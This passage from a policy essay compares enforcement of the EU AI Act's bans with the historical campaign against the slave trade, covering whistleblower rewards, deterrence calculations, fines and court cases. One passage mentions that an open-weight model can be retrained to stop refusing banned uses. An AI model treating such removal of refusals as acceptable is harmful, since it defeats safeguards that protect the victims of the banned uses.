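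A similar rule would suit the telemarketing company. The technician who installed the speech model and the supervisors who used its scores may all fear that reporting the company would incriminate them. The AI Act's fines fall mainly on companies, but employees may not know that, and the agency would give up almost nothing by clearly promising them leniency. The promise would matter more to the image service's staff, who could go to prison for making the pictures.

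### Rewards in the United States today

American law still lets private people sue on the government's behalf, much as the 1818 act did. Under the False Claims Act, which dates from 1863, anyone who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can file a suit. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. An informer whose case succeeds receives 15 to 25 percent of the money if the department joined, and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. Informers filed 979 such suits in the 2024 fiscal year. Cases of this kind brought in about $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion recovered under the law that year.

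The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, runs a separate scheme that Congress created in 2010. It pays 10 to 30 percent of the money collected to people whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Informants can stay anonymous if a lawyer files for them. The commission can reduce an award if the person delayed unreasonably or took part in the offence. By the end of the 2024 fiscal year it had awarded more than $2 billion, including $279 million to one person.

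The best-known evidence that rewards work is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where informers can often sue under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills. In other industries, employees exposed only 14%. The study found no sign that the stronger incentive led to more frivolous suits. Rewards probably don't explain the whole gap, since health care may differ from other industries in other ways that encourage reporting.

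Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos partly avoided that problem in a 2021 study of court rulings that made False Claims Act suits more or less rewarding in different parts of the country. Where the incentives grew stronger, informers filed more suits, and the Justice Department joined a larger share of them. If the extra suits had mostly been worthless, that share should have fallen.

Britain's financial regulators looked at the American schemes in 2014 and found no empirical evidence that rewards had increased the number or quality of reports. They also worried about malicious reports and people entrapping their colleagues. The British government has since become more willing to pay. In November 2025 its tax authority began offering informers 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax collected in large cases.

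Rewards do attract a lot of useless reports, even if they don't attract many false lawsuits. The Securities and Exchange Commission received almost 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and gave awards to 47 people. A large American agency can sort through that many tips, but the small team that enforces the AI Act in Denmark could not. It could reduce the burden by paying only for reports that include a document or other evidence it can check, and by requiring anyone who wants a reward to sign a statement that the report is true.

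### Whistleblower law for AI

The EU protects people who report banned AI uses but does not pay them. In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online channel where people can report violations of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026, when the enforcement rules also took effect. People who used the channel earlier could not count on that protection unless the conduct they reported also broke a law that was already covered, such as EU privacy law.

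The whistleblower law protects employees, contractors and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. An employer who dismisses one of them has to prove that the report was not the reason. This rule is valuable because an employee can rarely prove what a manager was thinking. The telemarketing company's supervisor would do best to write to the Danish authorities, not the AI Office.

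American protection is patchier. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Banning a use removes that difficulty, because an employee who reports it is reporting illegal conduct.

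In the same article, Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and the article argues that this uncertainty is enough to keep other employees quiet.

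California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has protected some AI workers since January 2026. It covers employees who assess or manage safety risks at developers of the most powerful models and who report a violation of the act or a specific danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also give staff a way to report anonymously inside the company. The act would not help a call-centre supervisor in California, because it concerns the risks of building advanced models rather than how ordinary businesses use them.

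A federal bill would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect workers who report AI security flaws or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says 22 groups have backed the bill and that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from speaking up. Neither the bill nor California's law offers informants a reward.

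The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result. Rewards suit smuggling because moving thousands of chips involves brokers, accountants and warehouse workers, any of whom might notice false paperwork. Some of the companies that sell or ship the chips are also rich enough to pay a very large fine.

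### How large a reward would have to be

Suppose the telemarketing company's supervisor earns €60,000 a year. If the company finds out who reported it, the supervisor might spend two years out of work and then earn €10,000 a year less for the next ten, a total loss of €220,000. With an even chance of being found out, the expected cost of reporting is €110,000.

The EU offers no reward, but suppose it paid a fifth of any fine. For small and medium-sized businesses, the AI Act's highest fine is €35 million or seven percent of turnover, whichever is lower. A company with two hundred agents would probably qualify. If its turnover is €15 million, the highest fine would be €1.05 million, and the supervisor's share would be €210,000. If one report in four leads to a fine that the agency collects, the reward is worth €52,500 on average, less than half the expected cost.

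| Change to the scheme | Expected reward | Expected cost to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | €52,500 | €110,000 |
| Raise the share from 20% to 30% | €78,750 | €110,000 |
| Cut the chance of being found out from 50% to 20% | €52,500 | €44,000 |

In this example, secrecy helps more than a bigger share, but it is hard to achieve in a small office. If five people know about the scores and one reports the company, a manager who guesses at random will be right one time in five. The agency can make guessing harder by presenting its visit as part of a routine inspection of several telemarketers. The Danish agency could plausibly do this, because it recently inspected companies in that industry.

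The calculation assumes that the agency imposes the highest fine it can, which would be unusual for a small company's first offence. It also leaves out conscience, which leads some people to report at a heavy loss, as Kokotajlo was willing to do. Offering informants a share of the fine works much better against big companies. A fifth of the highest fine on a company with a turnover of €1 billion would be €14 million, worth €3.5 million on average at the same odds of success.

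A share of a fine is worthless if nobody can collect the fine. An informant entitled to a fifth of Clearview's European fines, which total about €96 million, would be owed about €19 million but would so far have received nothing. An employee who turned in the image service's operators could also end up with nothing. The American informers of 1818 had the same problem when forfeitures never reached the Treasury.

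Governments should pay informants a fixed sum from public funds, as Parliament did with head money and Congress did with its $50 bounty. An informant with an expected cost of €110,000 and a one-in-four chance of success would need a reward of €440,000 to break even. A government might reasonably refuse to spend that much on one call centre, but the reward would be worthwhile if it closed a service that makes 100,000 abusive images a day. The government should pay once the evidence identifies the operators or shuts the service down, rather than wait for a conviction that a foreign court may never deliver.

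A salary is another option, and Sanchez shows how well it can work. It makes sense if the informant can report on many offenders over several years, as the moderator of a forum for trading image generators might. It makes less sense for the supervisor, who has one employer and one secret to report.

### Customers and people affected

Customers are usually less helpful than employees. The people the telemarketing company calls have nothing to report. The image service's users know what it does, but they want the pictures, and reporting the service would mean admitting that they had used it to make banned material. Planters who bought smuggled captives had the same reasons to keep quiet. The businesses that hire the telemarketer to sell their products are more promising informants. If a sales report mentions each agent's mood, a client might ask where the figure came from, and could lose its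 own reputation by ignoring the answer.

The people a banned system is used on have the strongest motive to complain, and the AI Act lets anyone complain to the national authority, but they often don't know enough to do so. The two hundred agents might suspect something if bored-sounding colleagues kept getting the worst shifts, but they could not see the scores. EU privacy law lets each agent ask the company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. A trade union could have all two hundred ask on the same day, so the company would not know who was suspicious. A dishonest company might leave out the scores, but it would then have given two hundred people a false answer that a single leaked spreadsheet would expose.

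Victims of the image service may discover the pictures when a classmate or colleague shares them. They can prove that the pictures exist but can seldom identify who runs the service. An employee would know the operators, though he or she may never have met a victim. A regulator should therefore treat victims' complaints as a reason to look for an insider. Several complaints about similar pictures would also help the regulator decide which service justifies a large reward.

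### Offenders who work alone

Sanchez could learn so much because a slaving voyage needed many people to repair the ship, supply the food, recruit the sailors and bribe the officials, and any of them might talk. A banned AI use can involve far fewer people. If each person who knows about an offence has a 5% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 79% with thirty people and 23% with five. AI agents that can install and maintain software will probably reduce the number of people who need to know.

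An offender who works alone has no colleagues to report them. The most likely informants are a partner or relative who sees the screen, someone who receives the generated images, and the person who supplied the tool. The supplier may be the most useful, because police who arrest the seller of an image generator may also find a list of buyers. A promise of leniency could persuade the seller to explain how to read the list.

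Developers might sometimes prevent banned uses by designing AI models to refuse them. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, and thought in 2024 that a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time. A company that runs its model on its own machines could also report customers who keep trying to use it for something banned. But someone with an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing. If that person makes the pictures at home and never shows them to anyone, the police will probably find them only while investigating something else.

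## Conviction rates and deterrence

An informant may lead the Danish agency to the telemarketing company, but other companies will keep scoring their workers' emotions unless they expect to lose more than they gain. Slave traders made the same calculation, with a fair chance of losing a ship but almost no chance of going to prison.

### Crews that went free

The mixed commissions could confiscate ships but could not try their crews. Martinez quotes British judges at Sierra Leone, who complained in 1841 that crews were "invariably thrown loose on the coast". These sailors then helped man other slavers that would otherwise have been short of hands. The judges wanted to hold crews until the sailors' own governments could try them, but Palmerston had refused because he saw no legal authority for it.

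A trial at home did not always lead to punishment either. Brazilian courts acquitted sailors whom a mixed commission had declared pirates. Britain made slave trading a felony in 1811, and a court in Sierra Leone convicted three traders the next year. It sentenced one to three years' hard labour and another to seven years in a penal colony. The governor pardoned the third, Samuel Samo, who had to promise never to trade in slaves again.

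Sailors who went free had good reason to sign on again. According to American Heritage, an ordinary seaman on the *Rebecca*'s 1859 voyage earned $1,500, several years' pay for a labourer. The captain and the mate got $5,000 each.

### Few convictions under American law

From 1820, American law treated slave trading as piracy, punishable by death. Other provisions, collected in *Title 71 The Slave Trade*, made offenders forfeit twice the value of their share in the captives. *Blind Justice* (Sparks, 2017) states that the American laws eventually became the toughest in the world.

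American courts tried 103 ships that the navy had captured between 1837 and 1862. Marques (2013), in *The United States and the Transatlantic Slave Trade to the Americas, 1776-1867*, used the historian Warren Howard's lists of cases to count the people whom the government prosecuted between 1839 and 1862:

| Role | People prosecuted |
|---|---|
| Seamen | 92 |
| Captains | 44 |
| Owners and agents | 28 |
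| Mates | 20 |
| Buyers of captives | 12 |
| Charterers | 6 |
| Supercargoes (in charge of a ship's business) | 5 |
| Total | 207 |

The list includes only 44 captains, so more than half of the captured ships' captains probably never faced a charge. This estimate is rough because some defendants had sailed on ships that the navy did not capture. Marques thinks most of the owners and agents were intermediaries for the Portuguese and Spanish merchants who controlled the trade.

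Courts convicted few slave traders and usually gave those they convicted light sentences. One captain convicted in the 1850s, probably the *Julia Moulton*'s, received two years in jail and a $200 fine, and President Buchanan pardoned him in 1857. In 1860 a court convicted four sailors from the slaver *Erie* of serving on it voluntarily. It fined them $1 each and sent them to prison for three and a half months, according to *Nathaniel Gordon*, an online biography of the ship's captain. Marques counts at least eight presidential pardons for slave traders in about twenty years. The US government executed only one slave trader, Gordon.

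### Why so few cases succeeded

Prosecutors had trouble proving that a ship was meant for the slave trade. In Marques's account, the New York prosecutor Theodore Sedgwick gave several reasons. Traders had stopped carrying manacles, and they built the slave deck during the voyage. Food and water casks alone were weak evidence, and some ships loaded the casks only after clearing customs. Many sailors didn't know where they were going, so they made poor witnesses.

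A ship's ownership was just as hard to prove. Under the 1820 act, a court could convict a foreigner only if an American owned the ship. The *Haidee* had landed captives in Cuba, but the accused crew members were all foreigners, and prosecutors could not show that an American owned it.

Many defendants never stood trial. American Heritage explains that captains stayed in jail only until somebody raised their bail, which was low, and that they promptly forfeited it. One captain, jailed in the 1830s for bringing captives from Cuba to Florida, got out on $400 bail and boasted that no American jury would hang him. The pay of the *Rebecca*'s captain for one voyage would have covered that sum twelve times. Other defendants escaped. In early 1861 a gang in Charleston reportedly freed Joseph Stackpole, captain of the slaver *Bonita*, on his way from the courtroom back to the navy ship that held him.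 The British consul suspected that a naval officer had helped.

The US government did not try very hard to enforce its laws against the slave trade. According to HistoryNet, a federal prosecutor in New York had little interest in slaving cases, and President Buchanan had said he would never hang a slaver. Batterson (2013) argues in *An ill-judged piece of business* that the government always put other aims first, including protecting American commerce and slavery. She finds that it was much better at keeping captives out of the United States than at stopping Americans from carrying them elsewhere.

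The death penalty for slave trading probably made convictions less likely. Soodalter mentions a prosecutor who refused to see a man hanged for the crime, and jurors may well have felt the same. In 1860 Senator Henry Wilson, an opponent of slavery, proposed replacing death with life imprisonment so that courts would convict more often.

### The *Wanderer*

Charles Lamar, a rich businessman in Savannah, Georgia, thought the ban on importing slaves was unjust and meant to break it. "What is the difference between going to Africa and Virginia for negroes?" he asked his father in a letter quoted in *The Slave Ship Wanderer* (Wells, 1967).

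Lamar first found out how much the authorities would tolerate. In 1857 officials seized his ship *E. A. Rawlins*, which was carrying rice, lumber, whiskey and guns. Slavers typically carried such goods, but so did honest traders, and the government let the ship go. Officials seized it again in 1858 when it came back from Africa without proper papers, but released it for lack of evidence. When they refused to let another of his ships fetch "African emigrants", Lamar published a pamphlet arguing that officials could not stop an owner from sending out a ship until they had enough evidence for an arrest.

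Lamar then helped to buy the *Wanderer*, a luxury yacht that was faster than most steamships. In late 1858 it landed more than 400 captives on an island off Georgia, and his associates sold them around the South. Newspapers across the country covered the story. The federal judge for Georgia was Lamar's father-in-law.

Prosecutors in the *Wanderer* case had ample evidence that somebody had broken the law, but they could not get a conviction for slaving. In *United States v. Corrie* (1860), a case against the yacht's registered owner, the federal court in South Carolina held that merely landing captives in a state to sell them was not piracy. The next month a Charleston jury heard the case against J. Egbert Farnum, who had sailed on the yacht, and could not agree after thirty hours without food or rest. Osborne's *In Charleston, South Carolina, all charges in the Wanderer slave ship case are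 dropped* recounts that the government then dropped the charges against Farnum and everyone else involved.

A local jury was unlikely to convict. When the navy had brought the captives from another slaver, the *Echo*, to Charleston in 1858, newspapers there demanded that the captives stay in South Carolina as slaves, and planters offered large sums for them, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Voyage of the Echo*. Even the loss of a ship could be temporary. A court condemned the *Wanderer*, but Lamar bought it back at the auction.

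### New York in 1861 and 1862

In August 1860 the navy caught Nathaniel Gordon off Africa on the *Erie* with 897 captives. His first trial ended with a divided jury, which Soodalter says was almost certainly due to bribery. By then Abraham Lincoln was president, and New York had a new federal prosecutor, Edward Delafield Smith. According to Marques, Smith sent detectives around the ports of New York and Boston to look for the *Erie*'s sailors. Four of them testified that Gordon was still in command after the captives came aboard. The second jury convicted him in twenty minutes, Lincoln refused a pardon, and Gordon was hanged on 21 February 1862.

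The law had not changed since 1820, but officials now enforced it. Judges set bail at $5,000 or $10,000 for some defendants. Officials arrested a deputy marshal they suspected of helping a captain escape. In December 1861 an informant told the British consul that slave traders in New York were alarmed, and that five had fled abroad before they could be arrested. In October 1862 a court sentenced Albert Horn, a leading organiser of voyages, to five years in prison. Lincoln pardoned him the following May. Based on Sparks's figures, this appears to have been the only pardon Lincoln gave in the four slave-trade cases he reviewed.

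An estimated 46 slaving voyages set out from American ports between 1859 and 1862, but only one did between 1863 and 1866. Marques gives much of the credit to the marshals and prosecutors in New York, though the Civil War and the search treaty with Britain also helped. Some traders moved instead of stopping, and the number of voyages from European ports hardly fell, from 21 to 19. A telemarketing company could similarly respond to vigorous enforcement in Denmark by moving its call centre abroad.

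### A formula for deterrence

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). An offender compares the gain from an offence with the punishment to expect on average, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If we divide that chance into three stages, a rational offender is deterred when:

gain < chance of detection × chance that the law reaches the offender × chance of conviction × penalty

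Each chance applies only to cases that got through the previous stage. The simple formula applies to offenders who know the odds, can pay the penalty and care only about the average result. It overstates the deterrence needed for people who dislike risk and understates it for those who expect never to be caught.

For the owner of a slave ship, the main penalty was losing the ship and everything on it. Suppose he spends C on a voyage and earns R if it succeeds, and the chance of capture is p. His average profit is (1 − p) × R − C, so he breaks even when R = C / (1 − p). He needs revenue of 1.25 times his costs if the chance of capture is 20%, and 1.64 times if it is 39%.

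*American Heritage* estimates that the nearly 1,200 captives on the *Rebecca* might have sold for $400,000, and that the owners cleared about $150,000 after paying the crew and destroying the ship. Their costs were therefore about $250,000. At those prices, a trader would still break even if the navy caught 37.5% of his ships. A merchant who paid for ten such voyages and lost two would make $700,000, so he would see capture as a routine business expense.

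### How often slavers lost their ships

From 1830 to 1845, an average of 18.8% of known slaving voyages ended up before the mixed commissions. The share peaked at 39% for ships that set out in 1835, the year Spain accepted the equipment clause. Martinez calculated these figures from the database of slave voyages and warns that they are probably too high. Court records were one of the sources for the database, so it is more likely to include a ship that was caught than one that escaped. If the database missed a fifth of all voyages and every one of them escaped, the average would fall to about 15%.

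However, the mixed commissions' figures leave out ships that British admiralty courts condemned, so they understate a trader's total risk. Among historians who included the national courts, David Eltis estimated that the navies caught one slaver in five, and Christopher Lloyd estimated one in four. All these rates are well below the 37.5% that a voyage as profitable as the *Rebecca*'s could withstand.

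Capture made the trade more expensive. Martinez cites a wide range of evidence that slave prices rose significantly during the campaign. Insurance premiums also rose at times, some traders could not get insurance, and some insurers refused to cover ships seized under the treaties. But we can't attribute the whole rise in prices to the patrols, because demand for sugar and coffee was also growing. Higher prices discouraged planters from buying, but they also gave traders who avoided capture a larger reward. William Smith, a former judge at Sierra Leone, told Parliament that the campaign was a failure "because the demand for slaves will always create a supply".

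Deterrence seems to have worked where the risk of capture was much higher than average. Captain Edward Butterfield captured forty vessels between 1840 and 1842, and Portuguese merchants told him that he had taken at least three-fifths of the slavers that tried to leave his part of the African coast. At that rate, a successful voyage would need to earn 2.5 times its costs for a trader to break even. On one merchant ship, Butterfield found slave traders going home to Rio with their families because the business no longer paid.

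This success also harmed captives. Butterfield reported that the captives on the last ship he took had spent fourteen months in barracoons, or slave pens, because no slaver could leave the port. Some witnesses in Parliament thought that the patrols made traders pack more people into each ship. That would have been a rational response to a higher risk of capture, since the profits from successful voyages had to cover the losses from failed ones. Palmerston denied that the patrols had made the trade crueller.

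### What a €35 million fine is worth

The AI Act's highest fine is €35 million, but how well it deters companies depends on how likely they are to pay it. Suppose a regulator has a 2% chance of detecting a company that breaks the ban, a 50% chance of having legal reach over it once detected, and then a 60% chance of proving the case. The expected fine is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 × €35 million, or €210,000. These chances are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

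| Change | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | €210,000 |
| Make proof certain | €350,000 |
| Make sure the law always reaches the company | €420,000 |
| Double the fine to €70 million | €420,000 |
| Raise the chance of detection from 2% to 20% | €2.1 million |

The detection rate has the most room for improvement because it is so low. Winning every prosecution would less than double the expected penalty, but better detection could multiply it many times.

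The telemarketing company faces much less than €210,000. Under the lower limit for small businesses, its fine could be at most €1.05 million, or 7% of its €15 million turnover. If the emotion scores add €75,000 a year to its profits, the annual chance of detection is again 2%, and the chance of proving a violation is still only 60%, its expected fine is €12,600 a year, about a sixth of the added profit. This assumes the law is certain to reach the company, because it is in Denmark.

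To deter the company with the existing fine, the agency would have to raise its chance of detection to about 12%. If that chance stayed at 2%, lawmakers would have to raise the maximum fine to €6.25 million, about 42% of the company's annual turnover. The company probably could not pay that, and once a fine is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one does not deter it further.

The calculation leaves out lawyers' fees, bad publicity and angry employees, any of which might worry a manager more than the fine. It also assumes the maximum fine. The AI Act requires authorities to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether it was intentional, so a first offender would usually pay less.

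### EU fines so far

National authorities impose most of the fines for banned uses, and Marcelin reports that researchers worry enforcement could be uneven between countries. The AI Act's rules on fines have applied since August 2025, but its other enforcement rules did not apply until a year later, and many countries were slow to name their authorities. There are still too few cases to calculate a conviction rate.

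An older case suggests how large a fine for emotion scoring might be. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, under EU privacy law. The bank had used AI to analyse recorded customer service calls for signs of emotion, partly to decide which unhappy customers to ring back. A small telemarketer has much less money than a bank and is much harder to find.

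Under the AI Act, a small business that gives an authority false or misleading information can be fined at most €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover, whichever is lower. For the telemarketing company, that is €150,000, a seventh of the maximum for the banned use itself. If asked whether it scores its agents' emotions, the company might therefore think lying is worth the risk. A higher fine for lying would help, as would much lower fines for companies that confess before anyone asks.

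### Chip smugglers and abuse images

Criminal prosecutors have had more results, though mostly for related offences rather than the banned uses themselves. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the authorities had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in the wider investigation. Other export-control charges carry up to twenty years.

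The Commerce Department can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of an illegal sale, similar to the double forfeiture in the old slave-trade laws. Epoch AI's median guess was that a quarter of chip smuggling is detected. If one in five of those cases ended in the full civil penalty, the penalties would cost smugglers an average of 10% of the value of their sales (0.25 × 0.2 × 2). Many would consider that affordable. Prison is a stronger threat to the people who run such a business, provided they live where the authorities will arrest them.

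Courts have given long sentences in cases involving AI-made images of child abuse. In October 2024 a court in Bolton, England, sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years. He had used software with AI features to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, which he sold online. An undercover police officer caught him in a chatroom. In North Carolina, David Tatum, a child psychiatrist who had used AI to alter pictures of children, received 40 years in 2023. Both men had committed other serious offences against children, so we cannot tell from their sentences what a court would give for the images alone.

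These cases also suggest that dealing with customers exposes such offenders. One of Nelson's customers was a police officer. In another investigation, led by Danish police, the main suspect had sold access to AI-made abuse images through a website. Europol, the EU's police agency, announced in February 2025 that officers had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25.

American law may not cover someone who makes such pictures at home and shows them to nobody. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed one of the charges against Steven Anderegg, whom prosecutors accused of making thousands of abuse images with an open-weight model. The judge ruled that the constitution protected private possession of obscene images at home if they did not show a real child. The charges of producing and distributing the images remained, and the government appealed. As in the case against Corrie,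 prosecutors had evidence of what the defendant did but had to argue that the statute covered it.

### Certain punishment and severe punishment

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment. But *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin's review of research on real offenders, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people much more reliably than the severity of the sentence, and that making long prison terms even longer adds little deterrence.

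Harsher sentences can still deter some crime. Helland and Tabarrok, in *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), studied a Californian law under which a third conviction could bring a sentence of 25 years to life. They compared offenders who already had two convictions that counted under the law with similar offenders who had been tried for two such crimes but convicted of only one. The law reduced arrests in the first group by about 17 to 20%. They also found it an expensive way to prevent crime, because the state had to imprison so many people for decades.

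Most of this research concerns street crime, and a company may weigh costs more calmly than a burglar. Two studies of American workplace safety are closer to the telemarketer's situation. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared Californian businesses that received random safety inspections with similar ones that did not. Injury claims fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson found that when the safety agency issued a press release about one violator, nearby businesses in the same industry also improved. The agency would have needed 210 inspections to achieve the same improvement.

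The Danish agency could use both methods cheaply by inspecting some call centres at random each year and publicly naming those it found breaking the ban. Random visits would probably deter less than safety inspections do, because an inspector can't see an emotion score the way they can see an unguarded saw. Publicity may work better, since telemarketers depend on other businesses to hire them, and few businesses would want to be mentioned in an article about a telemarketer that broke the ban.

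Very heavy penalties can also make punishment less certain, as the death penalty did in New York. An official who must either bankrupt a small company or let it go may well let it go. This is an argument for the lower cap on fines for small businesses, even though the cap makes the deterrent calculated above look weak. A €100,000 fine imposed on one offender in eight would cost offenders as much on average as a €1.05 million fine imposed on one in 84.

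### Penalties other than fines

A fine works badly when the offender has no money the regulator can reach, as with Clearview AI, or can close the company and start another, as British telemarketers have done for years. In 2018 the British government said that its privacy regulator had collected only about half of the £17.8 million in fines it had imposed for nuisance calls, partly because companies went into liquidation. Later that year the government let the regulator fine company directors personally, by up to £500,000 each.

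British courts can also ban someone from running a company for two to fifteen years. A ban is most useful against a small business whose main asset is its manager's experience. Its effect does not depend on how much money the company has left, and it helps stop the same people from going straight back to work, a problem the judges at Sierra Leone described. Samuel Samo's promise in exchange for his pardon was an early version of such a ban. A ban does little to stop an anonymous operator who never registered a company, or a technician whom another company can hire.

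Forfeiture worked against slavers because the ship was valuable and hard to replace. It works against chip smugglers for the same reason, since a seized shipment may be worth tens of millions of dollars. But the telemarketing company's server might be worth only €30,000, and the company could rent another the same day. Taking the profits would hurt the company more. If the agency could show that the scores had earned the company €75,000 a year for four years, an order to hand over €300,000 would remove the gain, and a fine on top would make the company lose money by breaking the ban. It would be difficult to prove how much profit came from one piece of software, so a fixed sum for each worker scored might be more practical.

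Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, made the photo app Everalbum delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops, and ordered it to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. Deletion is a serious penalty when the model took years to build from data the company cannot collect again. Such an order could end a business, as Clearview argued in the British case.

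Deleting an open-weight model would hardly affect the telemarketing company, which could download it again in a few minutes. The agency should concentrate on what the company made itself, namely the scores, the recordings that staff labelled by emotion, and the program that joined them to the shift roster. The agency could then return without notice during the following year. It would be easier to prove that a second offence was deliberate, and the manager, knowing that inspectors might return, would expect a much higher chance of detection than 2%.

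## Enforcing where the service is sold and used

A surprise inspection might change the telemarketing company's behaviour, but the image service's operators live abroad and may never face one. They still need customers, who have to find the service and pay for it. Slave traders depended on buyers too, and the number of captives brought to Brazil and Cuba fell sharply when the governments there stopped traders from landing and selling them.

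### Why patrols could not end the slave trade alone

Martinez concludes that the slave trade was most vulnerable at the point of sale in the Americas. The ocean was too big for patrols to end the trade without help on land, and she compares the patrols to modern efforts to catch drug smugglers at sea. Palmerston and several naval officers thought Cuba and Brazil could end slave imports whenever they chose, by preventing landings, blocking sales and prosecuting traders.

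The slave trade was profitable enough to survive many captures. Sanjuan-Marroquin and Rodrigo-Alharilla (2023), in *‘No commercial activity leaves greater benefit’*, reconstructed the accounts of 17 voyages that traders in Havana organised between 1815 and 1830. Two lost money, and the other 15 made an average profit of about 100%, usually within six to nine months. The last five, from 1829 and 1830, made about 62%. At that rate, a trader could lose 38% of his ships and still break even, and the navies caught only about one in five. These voyages may not be typical, because traders destroyed most of their records.

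For many years the Cuban authorities hardly interfered with the slave trade. Havana port officials let ships sail when they were obviously fitted out for slaving. In 1836, more than fifteen years after Spain's treaty with Britain took effect, a Havana newspaper printed an advertisement for newly imported Africans. When a new governor, General Valdés, promised in 1841 to enforce the treaties, Palmerston replied that if the trade continued, the governor's promises would prove as "hollow and valueless" as his predecessors'.

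Valdés did act, and Martinez dates the change to 1842, when Havana's open markets for new captives closed. Spain passed a stricter law in 1845, and in January 1847 British officials in Havana reported that no slave ships were arriving or leaving. They thought enforcement had made captives so expensive that the trade was no longer profitable, presumably because planters refused to buy at those prices.

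The improvement in Cuba didn't last. Sugar prices rose in the 1850s, the authorities relaxed enforcement, and British officials put arrivals in 1853 at 12,500, the most in eleven years. In Brazil, where the government kept policing the coast after its law of 1850, the trade did not recover. Brazil punished some of the crew of the *Mary E. Smith*, the slaver that could find nowhere to land, and one American involved in the voyage died in prison. But the captives had gone short of food while the ship looked for a landing place, so a government that closes a market also has to rescue the captives already being shipped there.

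Some British witnesses wanted to go further and threaten the buyers. David Turnbull, a former consul in Havana, suggested letting the mixed commissions free people found on plantations unless there was proof that they had not been imported illegally. Planters would then have risked losing captives years after buying them. Martinez thinks Spain and Brazil would never have agreed to this.

### The raid at Gallinas

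The navy also tried to stop the trade on the African coast, before captives were put aboard ships. One of the main places where slavers loaded captives was the islands at the mouth of the Gallinas River, near today's border between Sierra Leone and Liberia. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman blockaded the river so closely that the Spanish traders could not ship anyone out, and their eight barracoons filled with captives. Denman had earlier commanded the prize crew that took the *Maria da Gloria* to Sierra Leone, which had made him a committed abolitionist.

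That November the governor of Sierra Leone sent Denman to rescue Fry Norman, a British subject whom the local king's son was holding with her child. Denman freed them, then threatened the king into signing a treaty that abolished the slave trade in his territory. With the king's permission, he spent three days destroying the barracoons and took 841 captives to Sierra Leone. Officials there estimated the traders' losses from the raid at between £100,000 and £500,000, according to *Denman's action at the Gallinas River*. The traders had also paid local suppliers for another 13,000 people they had not yet received.

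Palmerston compared the raid to taking a wasps' nest instead of catching the wasps one by one. Parliament gave Denman and his men £4,000, and two other captains carried out similar raids. Martinez writes that the slave trade in the region fell steeply and that traders as far away as Cuba were alarmed. The raid had destroyed buildings and stock, but planters across the Atlantic still wanted captives. Within about a year, three new slave depots had opened at Gallinas, with staff and goods that arrived on an American ship.

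Legal doubts then halted most of the raids. In May 1842 a government lawyer advised that international law did not allow the navy to blockade rivers and destroy buildings in countries at peace with Britain. Lord Aberdeen, who had replaced Palmerston as foreign secretary, circulated similar advice, and slavers soon heard of it. One of the Spanish traders sued Denman personally for £180,000, and Denman did not win the case until 1848.

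After that, the government's lawyers accepted that raids were lawful if a treaty with the local chief authorised them, as Denman's treaty had. A member of Parliament asked Commander Henry Matson what such a treaty was worth if the chiefs had signed it only because they had lost hope of continuing the trade. Matson answered that it had value "because you can enforce it." Before the lawyers accepted treaties as authority for raids, officers had needed other justifications. Jones destroyed barracoons near Gallinas in February 1845 and, in *Correspondence of Commodore Jones*, described the operation as obtaining satisfaction for injuries to British subjects.

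### Close blockade or distant patrol

The doubts also affected where the navy patrolled. Denman wanted warships to stay close to the loading places so that slavers could not take captives aboard. Inexperienced officers instead cruised far from the coast, which was safer, and hoped to meet loaded ships bound for the Americas.

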